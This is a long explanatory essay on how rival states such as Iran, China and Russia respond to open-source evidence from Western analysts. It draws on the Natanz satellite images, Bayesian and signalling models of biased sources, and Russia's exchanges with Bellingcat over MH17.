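# Whether rival states accept open-source evidence from Western analysts

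## What does it mean for a state to accept a foreign analyst's evidence?

In the early 1990s, dealers in the United States and Russia began selling pictures from the two countries' spy satellites. Since then, it has become much easier for researchers outside government to watch other countries' nuclear plants, missile fields and camps remotely. Most of these researchers work in the United States and Western Europe. Many of the sites they study are in Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, where officials often respond by talking about the researchers instead of the sites.

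A state can dismiss evidence without saying whether it is accurate, as Iran did in 2025. On 23 April that year the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that studies nuclear programmes, published satellite pictures of wall panels going up around a mountain beside Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Albright and Burkhard (2025) wrote in *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes* that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had visited neither of the two tunnel complexes under the mountain. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, replied the same day that Israel and "certain Special Interest groups" wanted to derail Iran's talks with the United States and would bring out "props like scary-looking satellite images" (quoted in Iran International's *Iran says 'scary-looking'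 satellite images of its sites meant to derail talks*). He added that the IAEA monitored every milligram of Iran's enriched uranium, but did not say whether there was a wall.

Araghchi clearly rejected something, but what he rejected is less clear. A government can publicly dismiss a report and still read it closely. It can also dispute a report in detail, which concedes that the report deserves an answer.

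### Open-source analysis, intelligence and inspection

The institute was doing open-source analysis, which means drawing conclusions from information anyone can lawfully obtain, such as satellite images, publications, job adverts and trade records. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual produced by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, defines open-source information as whatever any member of the public can "observe, purchase or request" without special legal status or unauthorised access. Observing includes reading a website that requires a login, so long as anyone may register. Purchasing includes paid databases, but not services sold only to the police. Requesting means using freedom-of-information laws, not writing to a stranger to ask what they know.

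Leaked and hacked data is a borderline case of open-source evidence, and a government that wants to accuse an analyst of theft will look for it first. OHCHR treats such data as technically open once it is public, but warns that law or ethics may still restrict its use. Ashdown (2022), in *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence*, notes that some civil society groups count leaked data bought online as open source, while others forbid their staff to handle it.

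Open-source analysts include journalists, hobbyists, students, opposition groups, companies and think tanks, along with former senior officials who keep informal links to weapons inspectors and intelligence leaders (Zegart, *The Self-Appointed Spies Who Use Google Earth to Sniff Out Nukes*). Some took up the work to check their own governments. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023), a report on a Princeton workshop, traces part of the field's growth to the unfounded American and British allegations about Iraqi weapons in the early 2000s. That history does not fit easily with the idea that the whole field is an arm of Western intelligence.

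Still, intelligence agencies work from the same material. ODNI, the office that coordinates the American agencies, defines open-source intelligence in *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026* as intelligence derived only from public or commercial information that addresses "specific intelligence priorities, requirements, or gaps". The main difference is that agency work must address those needs. An agency analyst studies a tunnel because a government needs to know about it, and answers through a chain of command to elected representatives. An outside analyst chooses the tunnel, publishes the result, and answers to nobody in particular. In Ashdown's account, an agency hides its process but has a known user, the state, while public analysts show much of their process and cannot tell who will use the result.

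Ashdown classifies work by its intent, counting work meant to support a decision maker as intelligence and work meant to inform the public as closer to journalism. This test is sensible but hard for Iranian officials to apply, because they can't see an analyst's intent in a photograph. The Natanz report fits both categories. Most of it describes road grading and culverts for the general reader, but one passage advises the United States on what to make clear to Iran in the negotiations.

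Official inspection differs because it rests on consent. IAEA inspectors may enter a plant and install cameras because the state has signed an agreement that lets them. A think tank has no right of entry and no power to demand an explanation. But the agency and think tanks can use some of the same evidence. In an April 2026 interview, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, pointed to satellite images when discussing where Iran's highly enriched uranium was likely to be, as Arab News' *Iran’s highly enriched uranium most likely still at Isfahan site* (2026) reported. Al-Sayed and her co-authors add that UN bodies and member states both have concerns about the neutrality of open sources, so who produced an image still matters when an international agency uses it.

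### What makes an analyst look aligned

Perceived national alignment is the belief that an analyst serves a particular state's interests, whether or not the analyst does. People infer it from the ties of the analyst's organisation, and the easiest ties to find are where the organisation is registered, who pays for it and where its staff used to work.

An organisation can turn down a funder, change whom it hires, or register elsewhere, though registering elsewhere is easier before it starts work. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes Common Space, a nonprofit that plans a satellite for journalists and aid workers and will need a jurisdiction outside US control. But nobody can change a past career or a nationality. Ashdown describes analysts who learn the trade in government, leave for a consultancy or a charity, and often move back and forth.

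Even the UN's manual has ties of this sort. The Berkeley centre that co-wrote it thanks the Open Society Foundations among its donors, and a US State Department official sat on the manual's editorial committee. A hostile reader could find these ties within minutes, though they don't make the manual wrong.

Analysts' ties to the companies that supply their satellite images get less attention and may matter more. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company whose satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, supplies images to much of the field, and defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of its business. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran, Planet delayed the release of new images of the region by four days, and later by fourteen. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold them indefinitely. Shakil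 (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do the same.

Planet restored its Middle East imagery in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) relays a New York Times story that commercial providers were limiting access to pictures of the region in early December, again at the request of the US government, their main customer.

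American law gives Washington a stronger tool than a request. Since 1992 every US satellite operator has needed a federal licence, and the licence contains a "shutter control" provision under which the government can order a company to withhold images. CJR notes that the government has never formally invoked it. In October 2001 the Pentagon simply bought all the available capacity of the one commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan at high resolution, and in 2026 asking was enough for Planet. (Its competitor Vantor also cut back, but said it had received no explicit request.)

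So an analyst who takes no government money can still lose access to images of a war because one government wants them withheld. Reporters turned to European, South American and Asian satellites during the blackout, which shows that this dependence can be reduced. But some of the free substitutes are much less sharp, and the episode gives rival states a fair complaint that one side influences which images anyone can see, even if the images are genuine.

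Analysts have more control over what they look at. Al-Sayed and her co-authors use "selective gaze" to describe analysts' focus on countries that already worry leaders in the United States and its allies. They describe a cycle in which policymakers single out an adversary, analysts buy images of its sites, the press reports the results, and politicians call for an investigation that raises new questions. The same methods work on American bases, so analysts could easily correct this in principle, but money, editors and public interest discourage it.

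Some analysts produce findings against interest, meaning results unwelcome to the state with which others think them aligned. In an often-told case from 2015, an Iranian opposition group announced that a Tehran company was hiding a nuclear facility in its basement. Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* (2019) recounts how the American analyst Jeffrey Lewis and his team showed within a week that the evidence was false; the company made identity cards and similar documents. This is a weak example, because the accusation was an attempt to wreck a nuclear deal that the US administration wanted, so disproving it suited the administration. Better examples come from March 2026, when several news organisations used commercial satellite images to show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on a school that killed 175 people, a finding unwelcome in Washington.

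Of all their ties to their home government, analysts can do least about its use of their findings. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, published evidence that China was building large numbers of missile silos, and the US government noticed, according to The Cipher Brief. Analysts can decline to write advice for officials, but they can't stop officials from reading their work. An organisation might cut or disclose every tie it controls and still look aligned with its home government to a rival that expects it to be.

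### Four replies and four levels of acceptance

A government that faces an unwelcome finding usually replies in one of four ways, or in some mixture of them.

- *Silence.* The institute first revealed the smaller Natanz tunnel complex in 2007, and Albright and Burkhard write that Iran has still not explained its exact purpose.
- *Source attack*, which disputes who produced the evidence and leaves the evidence itself unanswered. In 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the investigative group Bellingcat was "connected to special services", as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Moscow Accuses Bellingcat of Serving Western Intelligence*.
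- *Substantive rebuttal*, which disputes the evidence itself with data, documents or an alternative explanation. Against suspicions that the newer tunnels could hide nuclear material, Iran has said that one complex will house centrifuge assembly, replacing a workshop that sabotage destroyed in 2020, according to The Jerusalem Post.
- *Punishment*, such as sanctions or bans. In May 2026 the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms, among them MizarVision, which had published images of American military activity during the war. Washington's stated reason was that the firms had supplied imagery to Iran.

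The American example shows that both sides use punishment. In his post, Araghchi attacked the source and included one sentence that was phrased as a rebuttal but addressed uranium rather than the wall.

Acceptance also comes in levels, and a good deal of confusion follows from treating it as a single yes or no.

1. *Answering on substance.* The state treats the finding as worth disputing. A substantive rebuttal counts, however angry it is, and Iran's explanation of the centrifuge workshop reaches this level.
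2. *Citing the source.* The state relies on the analyst's work in its own statements. The nearest example from the Iran war involves a newspaper and not a government. The Washington Post used satellite images released by Iran to count damage at US bases, after checking them against Planet's older pictures and lower-resolution European ones.
3. *Acting on the findings.* The state opens an inquiry, lets inspectors in or changes what it is doing. After the reports about the school, the Pentagon at first disputed American responsibility; the secretary of war later told Congress that the strike was under investigation. The images may not have been the only reason for that.
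4. *Agreeing in advance that the evidence may feed an official process.* During negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a proposed clause would have set up ways for citizens to report their own state's violations, with protection for those who did. The negotiators did not agree to it, and hearing one's own citizens is a smaller concession than hearing foreign analysts.

A state need not go through these stages in order. It can act on a finding without ever citing it, so it can reject a report in public and use it in private. A foreign minister's reply is meant for voters, negotiators and undecided governments, and conceding one report makes the next one harder to dismiss. But the state can read the report without conceding anything. It already knows what is inside its own tunnel, for example, but it may not know how much of the work outsiders can see.

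As one would expect, there is little direct evidence that states privately use foreign analysts' findings. Ashdown mentions public webcams overlooking ports and military facilities that went offline after published reports drew attention to them, so somebody had evidently noticed the reports. The day before Araghchi spoke of props, Iran's nuclear chief said that work was under way to "expand protective measures" at nuclear sites, apparently referring to projects like the wall. His remark shows at least that Araghchi's dismissal was not a reliable sign of what the government knew.

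The strongest claim comes from American officials and members of Congress, who fear that Iran uses commercial satellite pictures to target US bases. If they are right, Iran relies in wartime on the kind of image its foreign minister mocked. But in May 2026 CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces were using any American company's images, and Iran has satellite sources of its own.

The difference between the levels matters most for agreements. Verification, in which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, needs an accepted way to raise a suspicion and get an answer. Even if the accused state never agreed to consider a finding, other states may respond to it by hardening their terms in a negotiation or imposing sanctions. But the finding cannot easily start an agreed procedure, because the accused state can correctly reply that it never agreed to this. Even the IAEA has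 this problem. It holds that states must tell it in advance when they intend to build a nuclear facility, and Iran denies that it has to. On the day the institute published its pictures, Grossi said he had repeatedly asked Iran what the tunnels were for. In AFP's *UN watchdog asks Iran to clarify tunnels but upbeat on deal* (2025), he described Iran's answer as "it's none of your business". A think tank's finding could trigger an inspection only if the accused state had agreed to that arrangement beforehand, without knowing what the analysts would later find.

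## Why would a state discount evidence because of who produced it?

It can be sensible for a state to consider who wrote a report, though this can also be a way to avoid dealing with its contents. An official in Moscow cannot walk around an American missile base, and an official in Nairobi cannot inspect an American or a Russian one, so both have to rely on other people's observations. If a source would say the same thing whatever it saw, its report is very weak evidence. Officials can partly calculate how much to discount a report.

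### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose that two states have signed an agreement, and that an observer puts the chance that one of them is breaking it at 10%. Then a tracker, meaning an organisation that regularly publishes measurements of the activity in question, reports a violation. The rule gives the new chance as:

(0.10 × T) / (0.10 × T + 0.90 × F)

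T is how often the tracker reports a violation when there is one, and F is how often it reports a violation when there is none.

If a neutral tracker with a T of 90% and an F of 5% examined 1,000 cases, 100 of which involved a violation, it would correctly report 90 of those violations and wrongly report a violation in 45 of the other 900 cases. So 90 of its 135 accusations would be correct, and an accusation would raise the chance of a violation from 10% to about 67%.

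Suppose the observer thinks a tracker is aligned with the accused state's rival, and expects it to report 99% of real violations but also to report a violation in 60% of the cases where nothing happened. If 100 of 1,000 cases are real violations, the tracker will make 99 correct accusations and 540 false ones, so an accusation raises the chance of a violation only from 10% to about 15%.

| | Neutral tracker | Aligned tracker |
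|---|---|---|
| Reports a violation when there is one | 90% | 99% |
| Reports a violation when there is none | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a violation after it reports one | about 67% | about 15% |
| Chance of a violation after it reports none | about 1.2% | about 0.3% |

The bottom row shows that the observer should be more reassured when the aligned tracker finds nothing than when the neutral tracker does, because an organisation so eager to accuse would almost certainly have accused if it could. Findings that go against the producer's interest therefore carry the most weight. The news reports that tied the United States to the strike on the Iranian school were persuasive partly for this reason.

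The example also shows that dismissing the evidence completely is rarely justified. The aligned tracker's accusation still raises the chance from 10% to 15%, and five such accusations would raise it to about 58% if they were independent. They often aren't, because Western analysts share image suppliers and read each other's work.

An all-clear is valuable only if the tracker is both hostile and good at finding violations. If the aligned tracker were careless and caught only 70% of real violations, its all-clear would still leave about an 8% chance of a violation.

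T and F are also the observer's beliefs about the tracker, which may be wrong. Two honest observers with different beliefs will draw different conclusions from the same report, so an attack on the source can legitimately try to change those beliefs. When Lavrov said that Bellingcat was connected to special services, he was in effect telling listeners to use a high F, meaning that Bellingcat often accuses the innocent. That claim is relevant, but a list of Bellingcat's false accusations would be much stronger evidence for it than a list of its funders.

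### Advice from people who want something

Unlike the trackers in the worked example, who have fixed habits, real analysts can choose their words and know that their readers are suspicious. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models this situation. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message that affects the two of them only through the action the receiver then takes. They want somewhat different things, and both know it.

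Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender will not report precisely in such a case. The sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in. (The original proof contained errors, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, repaired it and confirmed the theorem.)

A numerical example shows why. Suppose the seriousness of a breach is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the analyst always wants the reader to react as if it were 10 points worse than it is. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the reader's reaction and the one that side wants. If the reader took the analyst's figures at face value, the analyst would add 10 to each. The reader would learn to subtract 10, the analyst would add more, and soon the exact figures would mean nothing.

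The analyst can still be credible using two vaguer words, "minor" for a breach below 30 and "serious" for one above it. The reader then reacts at the average of each range, 15 or 65. An analyst who sees a breach of exactly 30 wants a reaction of 40, halfway between those two, and so gains nothing by exaggerating. But if the analyst's slant grows from 10 points to 25, even these two words stop being credible, and the reader should ignore the analyst.

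In general, communication carries more information when the two parties' preferences are closer. A rival government could therefore reasonably believe a hostile think tank's claim that something serious is happening but ignore its estimate of how serious it is.

This probably overstates the discount that open-source analysis deserves, because others can check some of what analysts publish. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with an older one in which information is verifiable, so senders can withhold it but cannot lie. Satellite analysis is somewhere in between. If a think tank invents a wall, anyone with access to another company's satellite images can expose it. Sites that the think tank never looked at, or looked at and left out, are much harder to notice. The purpose of a wall is also a matter of interpretation. A suspicious reader generally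 has more reason to worry about selection, which is the complaint behind the "selective gaze", than about forgery.

Reputation also helps make a source credible. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies are more credible because their own press is more likely to catch them lying. By the same argument, analysts would be more credible if they work where rival analysts and reporters can safely expose their false claims.

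### When a biased adviser is better

Calvert (1985), in *The Value of Biased Information*, asked which advisers a rational leader should consult. His advisers recommend one course or another with certain probabilities and may favour one course, but like the trackers above, they do not scheme. He assumed only that the leader wants the best outcome and that both the leader's knowledge and the advice are imperfect. He showed that under some reasonable conditions the leader should prefer biased advice, even if it is no easier to get than neutral advice.

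Suppose that, in the worked example, a government will lift sanctions only if the chance of a violation falls below 1%. The neutral tracker's report can't change this decision, because it leaves the chance at either 67% or 1.2%. The aligned tracker's report can, because an all-clear lowers the chance to 0.3%. A government that would impose sanctions once the chance passes 50% should consult the neutral tracker instead.

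Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy. A leader gains most when an adviser who usually favours a policy unexpectedly warns against it, since a neutral adviser's warning would be weaker. Calvert's result also implies that a leader who listens mainly to friendly sources may be acting rationally, and outsiders may find it hard to tell such a leader from one who simply dislikes bad news.

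### Why neutrality may not be enough

Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) models mediation. A party that is content with the status quo must decide how much to concede without knowing whether its opponent would fight for change. The mediator has imperfect information about the opponent. In one numerical example, this information moves the chance that the opponent is unwilling to fight from 50% to either 60% or 40%. War is bad for the mediator, who may or may not also care who gets what.

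A mediator who cares only about peace will always say that the opponent is ready to fight, whether or not she believes it, because saying that the opponent is bluffing would lead the contented party to concede less and make war more likely. The contented party therefore learns nothing from her. Kydd found that a mediator has a reason to tell the truth both when the opponent is bluffing and when it is ready to fight only if she somewhat favours the party she is talking to. She must care enough about that party's interests to tell it when a concession is unnecessary, without being so partisan that she would urge it to hold out when it would rather give way.

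Kydd illustrates this with two attempts at mediation. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, who sympathized with Britain, had an envoy warn Argentina's ruling general that the British would fight for the Falklands. The general did not believe the warning, though it was true. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, where the Russians warned Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Serbia could believe the warning because Russia was on Serbia's side. The two cases fit Kydd's model but are weak tests of it, and Kydd cites another scholar who doubts that the invasion threat mattered.

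Trackers differ from mediators, but part of the argument applies to both. A tracker that favours neither country may still badly want an agreement between them to survive. Both governments know that this gives the tracker a reason to play down violations.

Whether bias makes a source more credible depends on what the source is trying to get people to believe. In a later article, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), Kydd found that a mediator trying to build trust between two parties needs moderate views on the issue, and will fail if she is biased towards one side or cares only about cooperation. He also found that wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited amount of bias.

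### Three audiences for a denial

All of these models are about people who do not know the truth. An accused state usually does know it, as Iran does about its own tunnels. In terms of Bayes' rule, the state already puts the probability of a violation at 0% or 100%, and no report can change that. So more convincing evidence from a tracker would not stop a foreign ministry from rejecting a finding about its own country.

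The state's rejection is aimed at its own public and at third states, meaning governments outside the dispute that may have to vote, impose sanctions or choose a side. Its own officials are a separate audience, because they have to judge what the rival is doing. They need evidence about the rival's weapons, and it may come from the same foreign analysts their ministry has been denouncing.

### The state's own public

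Most of the experimental evidence is about how the public responds to criticism of human rights or policy, not to satellite images. The political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones has done much of the work on China. *Citizens and Condemnation* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2018) begins with the puzzle of why China's state newspapers often report foreign criticism that they could easily have censored.

Of the 1,337 instances in one dataset of foreign pressure on China over human rights between 1979 and 2011, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported 228. Pressure from the United States was up to 118% more likely to appear than pressure from other Western sources, and pressure from non-Western countries was less than a tenth as likely to appear as American pressure. In the four weeks after a geopolitical incident between China and the United States, the newspaper reported about five times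 as much American pressure as at other times.

The newspaper carried only 0.4% of the criticisms that contained specific new information, such as the names of people tortured, and was more likely to carry general condemnations. Open-source findings are nearly all specific. If Beijing treats them the same way, its media would probably publicise the analysts' hostility and omit specific findings such as coordinates.

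Gruffydd-Jones surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016 to see why a government might want its citizens to hear American criticism. He randomly divided them into three groups. One group read that a US spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China and said that "the Chinese government must improve the rights of women in China". Another read the same words attributed to an African Union spokeswoman, and the control group read nothing.

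Those who read the American criticism became about 6.6 percentage points less likely to say that women's rights in China were not good enough (p = 0.02), and their willingness to sign a petition for improvements fell by about 7.7 points. Criticism from the African Union, a neutral messenger, had no effect in either direction. Many of the people Gruffydd-Jones interviewed separately thought the African Union meant well but should look to its own problems first.

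A rational discount doesn't easily explain the American result. Distrust of a source can shrink its effect to nothing, but an accusation would make rational people think better of the accused only if they believed that the source accuses the innocent *more* often than the guilty. *The Effect of Biased Communications* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) models some ways this can happen when voters hear bad news about a candidate they like. Gruffydd-Jones favors the explanation that people were defending their country against an insult. Two findings support him. The backlash was stronger among people with more national pride, and it vanished when he told respondents that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government and not the Chinese people.

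Gruffydd-Jones's later paper, *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (2026), makes the backlash look narrower. In a June 2021 survey, he asked 1,163 Chinese internet users which of three articles they would like to read, and 397 chose one about American criticism of China's response to COVID-19. He then randomly gave everyone either the criticism or an article about monster films.

The criticism had no significant effect on people who had wanted to read it. Among those who had not, satisfaction rose by 3 points with the central government and by 4.8 points with local government, and people were 5.2 points more likely to call China democratic. Yet their opinion of China's COVID-19 policy barely changed, and their support for independent inquiries into the authorities' early response, including one by the United Nations, rose by 5 to 6 points. People can apparently resent a foreign accuser and still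 want an investigation. Gruffydd-Jones suggests that they may have expected an inquiry to clear their country.

People in democracies react in similar ways. Keen (2025), reviewing the political scientist Rochelle Terman's book *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, reports that Americans in Terman's surveys generally approved of international human rights criticism until it targeted the United States, which made them less willing to mobilise for human rights. According to Gruffydd-Jones, *Whose critique matters?* (Abramson, Menon and Gitlin, 2024), a study of how a critic's identity affects public opinion, found that criticism from non-Israelis made Israelis less supportive of efforts to improve Palestinians' rights.

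### From publics to governments

None of these surveys can show what a government believes or why it acts. The respondents were members of the public who read a sentence or a paragraph, while officials have their own intelligence reports and weeks to think. The texts were also condemnations that contained almost no evidence. A survey that showed people a picture of a missile silo and its location might produce different results. The *People's Daily* figures record what a state newspaper did, but as Gruffydd-Jones acknowledges, they are only indirect evidence of what Chinese leaders intended.

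Governments also sometimes give way to critics whom their citizens resent, so opinion surveys do not always predict what a government will do. In September 1993 China released its best-known dissident, Wei Jingsheng, six months before his sentence ended. In another article, on political prisoners, Gruffydd-Jones notes that the release came nine days before the vote on Beijing's bid for the 2000 Olympics.

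*The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2017) is the best of these studies for evidence about governments themselves. It uses the Universal Periodic Review, a United Nations procedure in which governments comment on each other's human rights records. The state under review must publicly accept or reject each recommendation. Terman and Voeten examined more than 40,000 recommendations and measured how close each pair of states was by their alliances, arms trade, aid and general political affinity. States were more lenient toward their partners, but criticism from a partner had more influence than criticism from others.

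This resembles the pattern in the worked example, where a friend's criticism is more believable because it goes against the friend's own interest. But other explanations fit just as well. A government may accept a friend's recommendation to please the friend, and accepting a recommendation in Geneva is much easier than carrying it out. In an essay for Public Seminar, Terman concludes from her research as a whole that public shaming is most common where it is least likely to work, because critics speak up most readily against rivals, and criticizing rivals often backfires.

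### Third states and the state's own officials

Much like the observer in the worked example, third states do not know whether the accusation is true, and they differ in how much they trust the tracker. An American ally might treat a Washington think tank as neutral and use that column, while one of China's partners treats it as aligned and uses the aligned column. Both could be reasoning correctly.

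The experiments on outside audiences also used members of the public, in this case Americans. *Champions and Pariahs* reports that when one country criticised another over human rights, Americans thought worse of the target and better of the critic, though how much depended on US relations with both countries. *Does defiance work* examines what happens when the target rejects the criticism. Rejection increased American support for Japan, an ally, but not for China. Audiences seem to discount denials by source too, so a government that relies on attacking the source of evidence risks having its own denials discounted in the same way. Rejection still weakened Americans' support for the local people whose rights were in dispute, so a denial can be useful even to a government that the audience distrusts.

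No comparable experiments have tested how officials judge a rival's conduct, but the arithmetic still applies, with the bias reversed. Suppose a Russian official is reading an American tracker's report on whether the *United States* is keeping an agreement. The official expects an American organisation to go easy on its own government, reporting only 40% of actual violations and wrongly reporting a violation in 1% of cases where there is none. If the tracker reports an American violation, the official's estimate of the probability of a violation rises from 10% to about 82%. If it finds that the United States is complying, the estimate falls only to about 6%.

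So Russian officials have good reason to read American criticism of America, but little to be comforted by American reassurance. This is a problem for an agreement, which needs regular reassurance because in most months there should be no violation to report. By Kydd's model, Moscow should more readily believe reassurance from someone it considers sympathetic to Russia. But Kydd also points out that such people are rare, since the more someone shares one side's outlook, the less they are likely to know about the other.

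## How has Russia answered Bellingcat?

On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch. The British blogger Eliot Higgins founded Bellingcat that year. For much of the next decade it worked to trace the missile launcher, and Russian officials disputed its findings. Police, judges and a UN agency later examined the same events, so Moscow's answers to Bellingcat can be compared with its answers to them.

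### What Bellingcat showed

The weapon was a Buk, a Soviet-designed missile system whose tracked launcher carries four missiles. Photographs and videos of a Buk near the crash site soon appeared online, and Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014) used them to reconstruct its route. Bellingcat located each picture by matching roads and landmarks to maps, a method called geolocation, and estimated the time from shadows. The launcher travelled east on a lorry from Donetsk through Zuhres and Torez to Snizhne, where it drove off under its own power about three hours before the crash. People in Torez had mentioned a missile launcher on Twitter between 12:07 and 12:26, hours before the crash gave anyone a reason to invent one. A later video, apparently from early the next morning, showed the launcher in separatist-held Luhansk with at least one missile missing.

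To link the launcher to Russia, Bellingcat collected 16 social media videos of a Russian military convoy travelling from Kursk towards the Ukrainian border between 23 and 25 June. Soldiers of the 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based near Kursk, had posted pictures that showed the same number plates. Eight of the videos showed a launcher that Bellingcat called "3x2" because the middle digit of its number had worn off. It matched a launcher that the magazine *Paris Match* had pictured in Donetsk on the day of the crash. Both had a transport symbol in the same position, the same stray splash of white paint and the same pattern of damage along the skirt above the tracks. Crews do not paint these markings in a standard place, so their positions vary between vehicles.

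The two skirts differed in one spot. Bellingcat said this was because it had digitally flattened the magazine's photograph, which would distort any damage that stuck outwards. Two of the convoy videos did show such damage in that place. The explanation is reasonable, although an analyst who wanted the skirts to match would also have looked hard for one.

In February 2016 the group shifted its focus from the vehicle to the brigade's personnel. Bellingcat's *MH17* (2016) described 14 officers of the brigade's 2nd Battalion and assigned ultimate responsibility to the Defence Ministry and President Vladimir Putin.

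### Dismissal, then correspondence

Russia had published its own version before Bellingcat published anything on the launcher's origin. On 21 July 2014 the Defence Ministry said the Luhansk video was filmed in Krasnoarmeysk, a town under Ukrainian control, and cited the address on a billboard in the background. Anyone could check this claim, and when Bellingcat did, it found the billboard in Luhansk.

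The ministry was much less specific about Bellingcat's own work. Its spokesman called the February 2016 report "a bunch of conspiracy theories" that deserved no serious comment, and said "bloggers and experts" had repeatedly debunked the group's earlier reports, according to Meduza's *Russia's Defense Ministry rejects new MH17 report by Bellingcat*. His quoted remarks attacked the source without identifying any errors.

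On 6 April 2016 the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that Bellingcat was using "fakes" to create "quasi-evidence" against Russia, "acting jointly with the current Ukrainian authorities". Higgins wrote to both ministries asking for examples, and Bellingcat published the letters. The Foreign Ministry replied on 14 April that Zakharova had meant the official investigators, not Bellingcat, when she spoke of working with Ukraine, though her statement is hard to read that way. The ministry gave no example of a fake and suggested that Higgins search the internet for Western criticism of his work.

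The same letter also made the more serious complaint that Bellingcat often cited Ukrainian state agencies, such as the YouTube channel of Ukraine's security service, the SBU, but "never" used information from other sides. The complaint about Ukrainian sources has some force, since the Luhansk video came from Ukraine's interior ministry. But Bellingcat had used information from other sides. It had examined and rejected the Russian Defence Ministry's claims, and its case against the 53rd Brigade relied heavily on what Russian soldiers had posted about themselves.

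### Testing Moscow's technical objections

Higgins asked again, and this time the Foreign Ministry sent a letter with specific objections. Bellingcat's *The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs Publishes "Their" Evidence of MH17 Fakery* (2016) reproduces them with the group's answers. The letter is rude and accuses Bellingcat of falsification throughout, but much of it is a substantive rebuttal, which is the lowest of the four levels of acceptance.

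The ministry first argued that the pictures showed different lorries, because a spare tyre was visible in one and not in the others. Bellingcat replied that the tyre was attached to the trailer, not the cab, and pointed it out in the blurrier images. Dutch judges later watched the footage themselves and concluded that the same lorry had carried the launcher towards Snizhne each time.

The ministry also said that the number 3x2 proved nothing, because Ukraine's army had kept the same Soviet numbering system, in which the first digit stands for the battalion. It was right about the numbering, but Bellingcat had matched the launcher by its paint and damage. Official investigators later used the first digit to place the launcher in the 53rd Brigade's 3rd Battalion.

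The ministry also objected to a photograph of a smoke trail, saying that the trail looked vertical and that a Buk missile always leaves a slanting one. But a slanting trail can look vertical to someone standing beneath the missile's path, which is where Bellingcat placed the photographer. Dutch forensic scientists later examined the pictures, camera and memory card of a man who had photographed a trail from his balcony in Torez, and found no sign of tampering. The judges combined his pictures with two others taken in Snizhne, and the lines of sight crossed just west of the village of Pervomaiskyi, near the field they identified as the launch site.

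The ministry claimed that Bellingcat had passed off a picture of an older missile, the Kub, as a Buk. The ministry seems to have misread the picture, which was a labelled diagram of several missiles.

Moscow's strongest answer concerned satellite images, where it undermined one of Bellingcat's methods but not its conclusion. In 2015 Bellingcat had accused the Defence Ministry of doctoring its pictures, based partly on error level analysis, which looks for edited areas by how they respond to compression. The ministry's letter quoted a specialist in the technique who had called Bellingcat's work an example of "how not to do analysis". Higgins conceded that people might disagree about the method and turned to simpler evidence. The ministry's picture dated 14 July showed a clump of trees and bushes that, according to other images, had already gone. In July 2016, specialists writing for the blog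 Arms Control Wonk used different software and found that the ministry had significantly altered its images, according to *#PutinAtWar*, an article by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

Higgins added that the ministry's examples summarised two posts by a LiveJournal blogger, in places almost word for word. If so, the ministry was relying on the kind of source it had criticised Bellingcat for using. Russia could also have offered much better evidence, such as a photograph of launcher 3x2 without the damage, a second launcher with the same marks, or the brigade's records for July 2014, but its letter included none of these.

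### Discrediting the police through Bellingcat

The Joint Investigation Team (JIT), made up of investigators and prosecutors from Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine, ran the official criminal inquiry. On 24 May 2018 it announced that the launcher came from the 53rd Brigade. The JIT's *Update investigation JIT MH17* (2018) records a Dutch police chief saying that Bellingcat had reached the same conclusion earlier, but that the JIT had carried out its own inquiry and compared many launchers. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, noted that much of the JIT's evidence had already appeared in Bellingcat's reports.

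The Foreign Ministry used the overlap to dismiss the JIT's evidence, saying the JIT had shown nothing but "a colorful video based on information fabricated by bloggers from the Bellingcat agency", the Russian state agency TASS reported. The Defence Ministry told the investigators to stop relying on "fakemakers from Bellingcat" and the SBU. RT, a state broadcaster, said that experts had refuted Bellingcat, and linked to a report by an anonymous group called "anti-Bellingcat". DFRLab had earlier found that an employee of Russia's state arms industry and an employee of a state-funded think tank led the group.

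This was mostly an attack on the source, using Bellingcat's reputation to discredit the police. But the Foreign Ministry also listed what Russia had given the Joint Investigation Team: declassified technical data on Buk missiles, the manufacturer's experimental results, and radar data that it said nobody could falsify. Moscow evidently gave official investigators much more than it gave Bellingcat.

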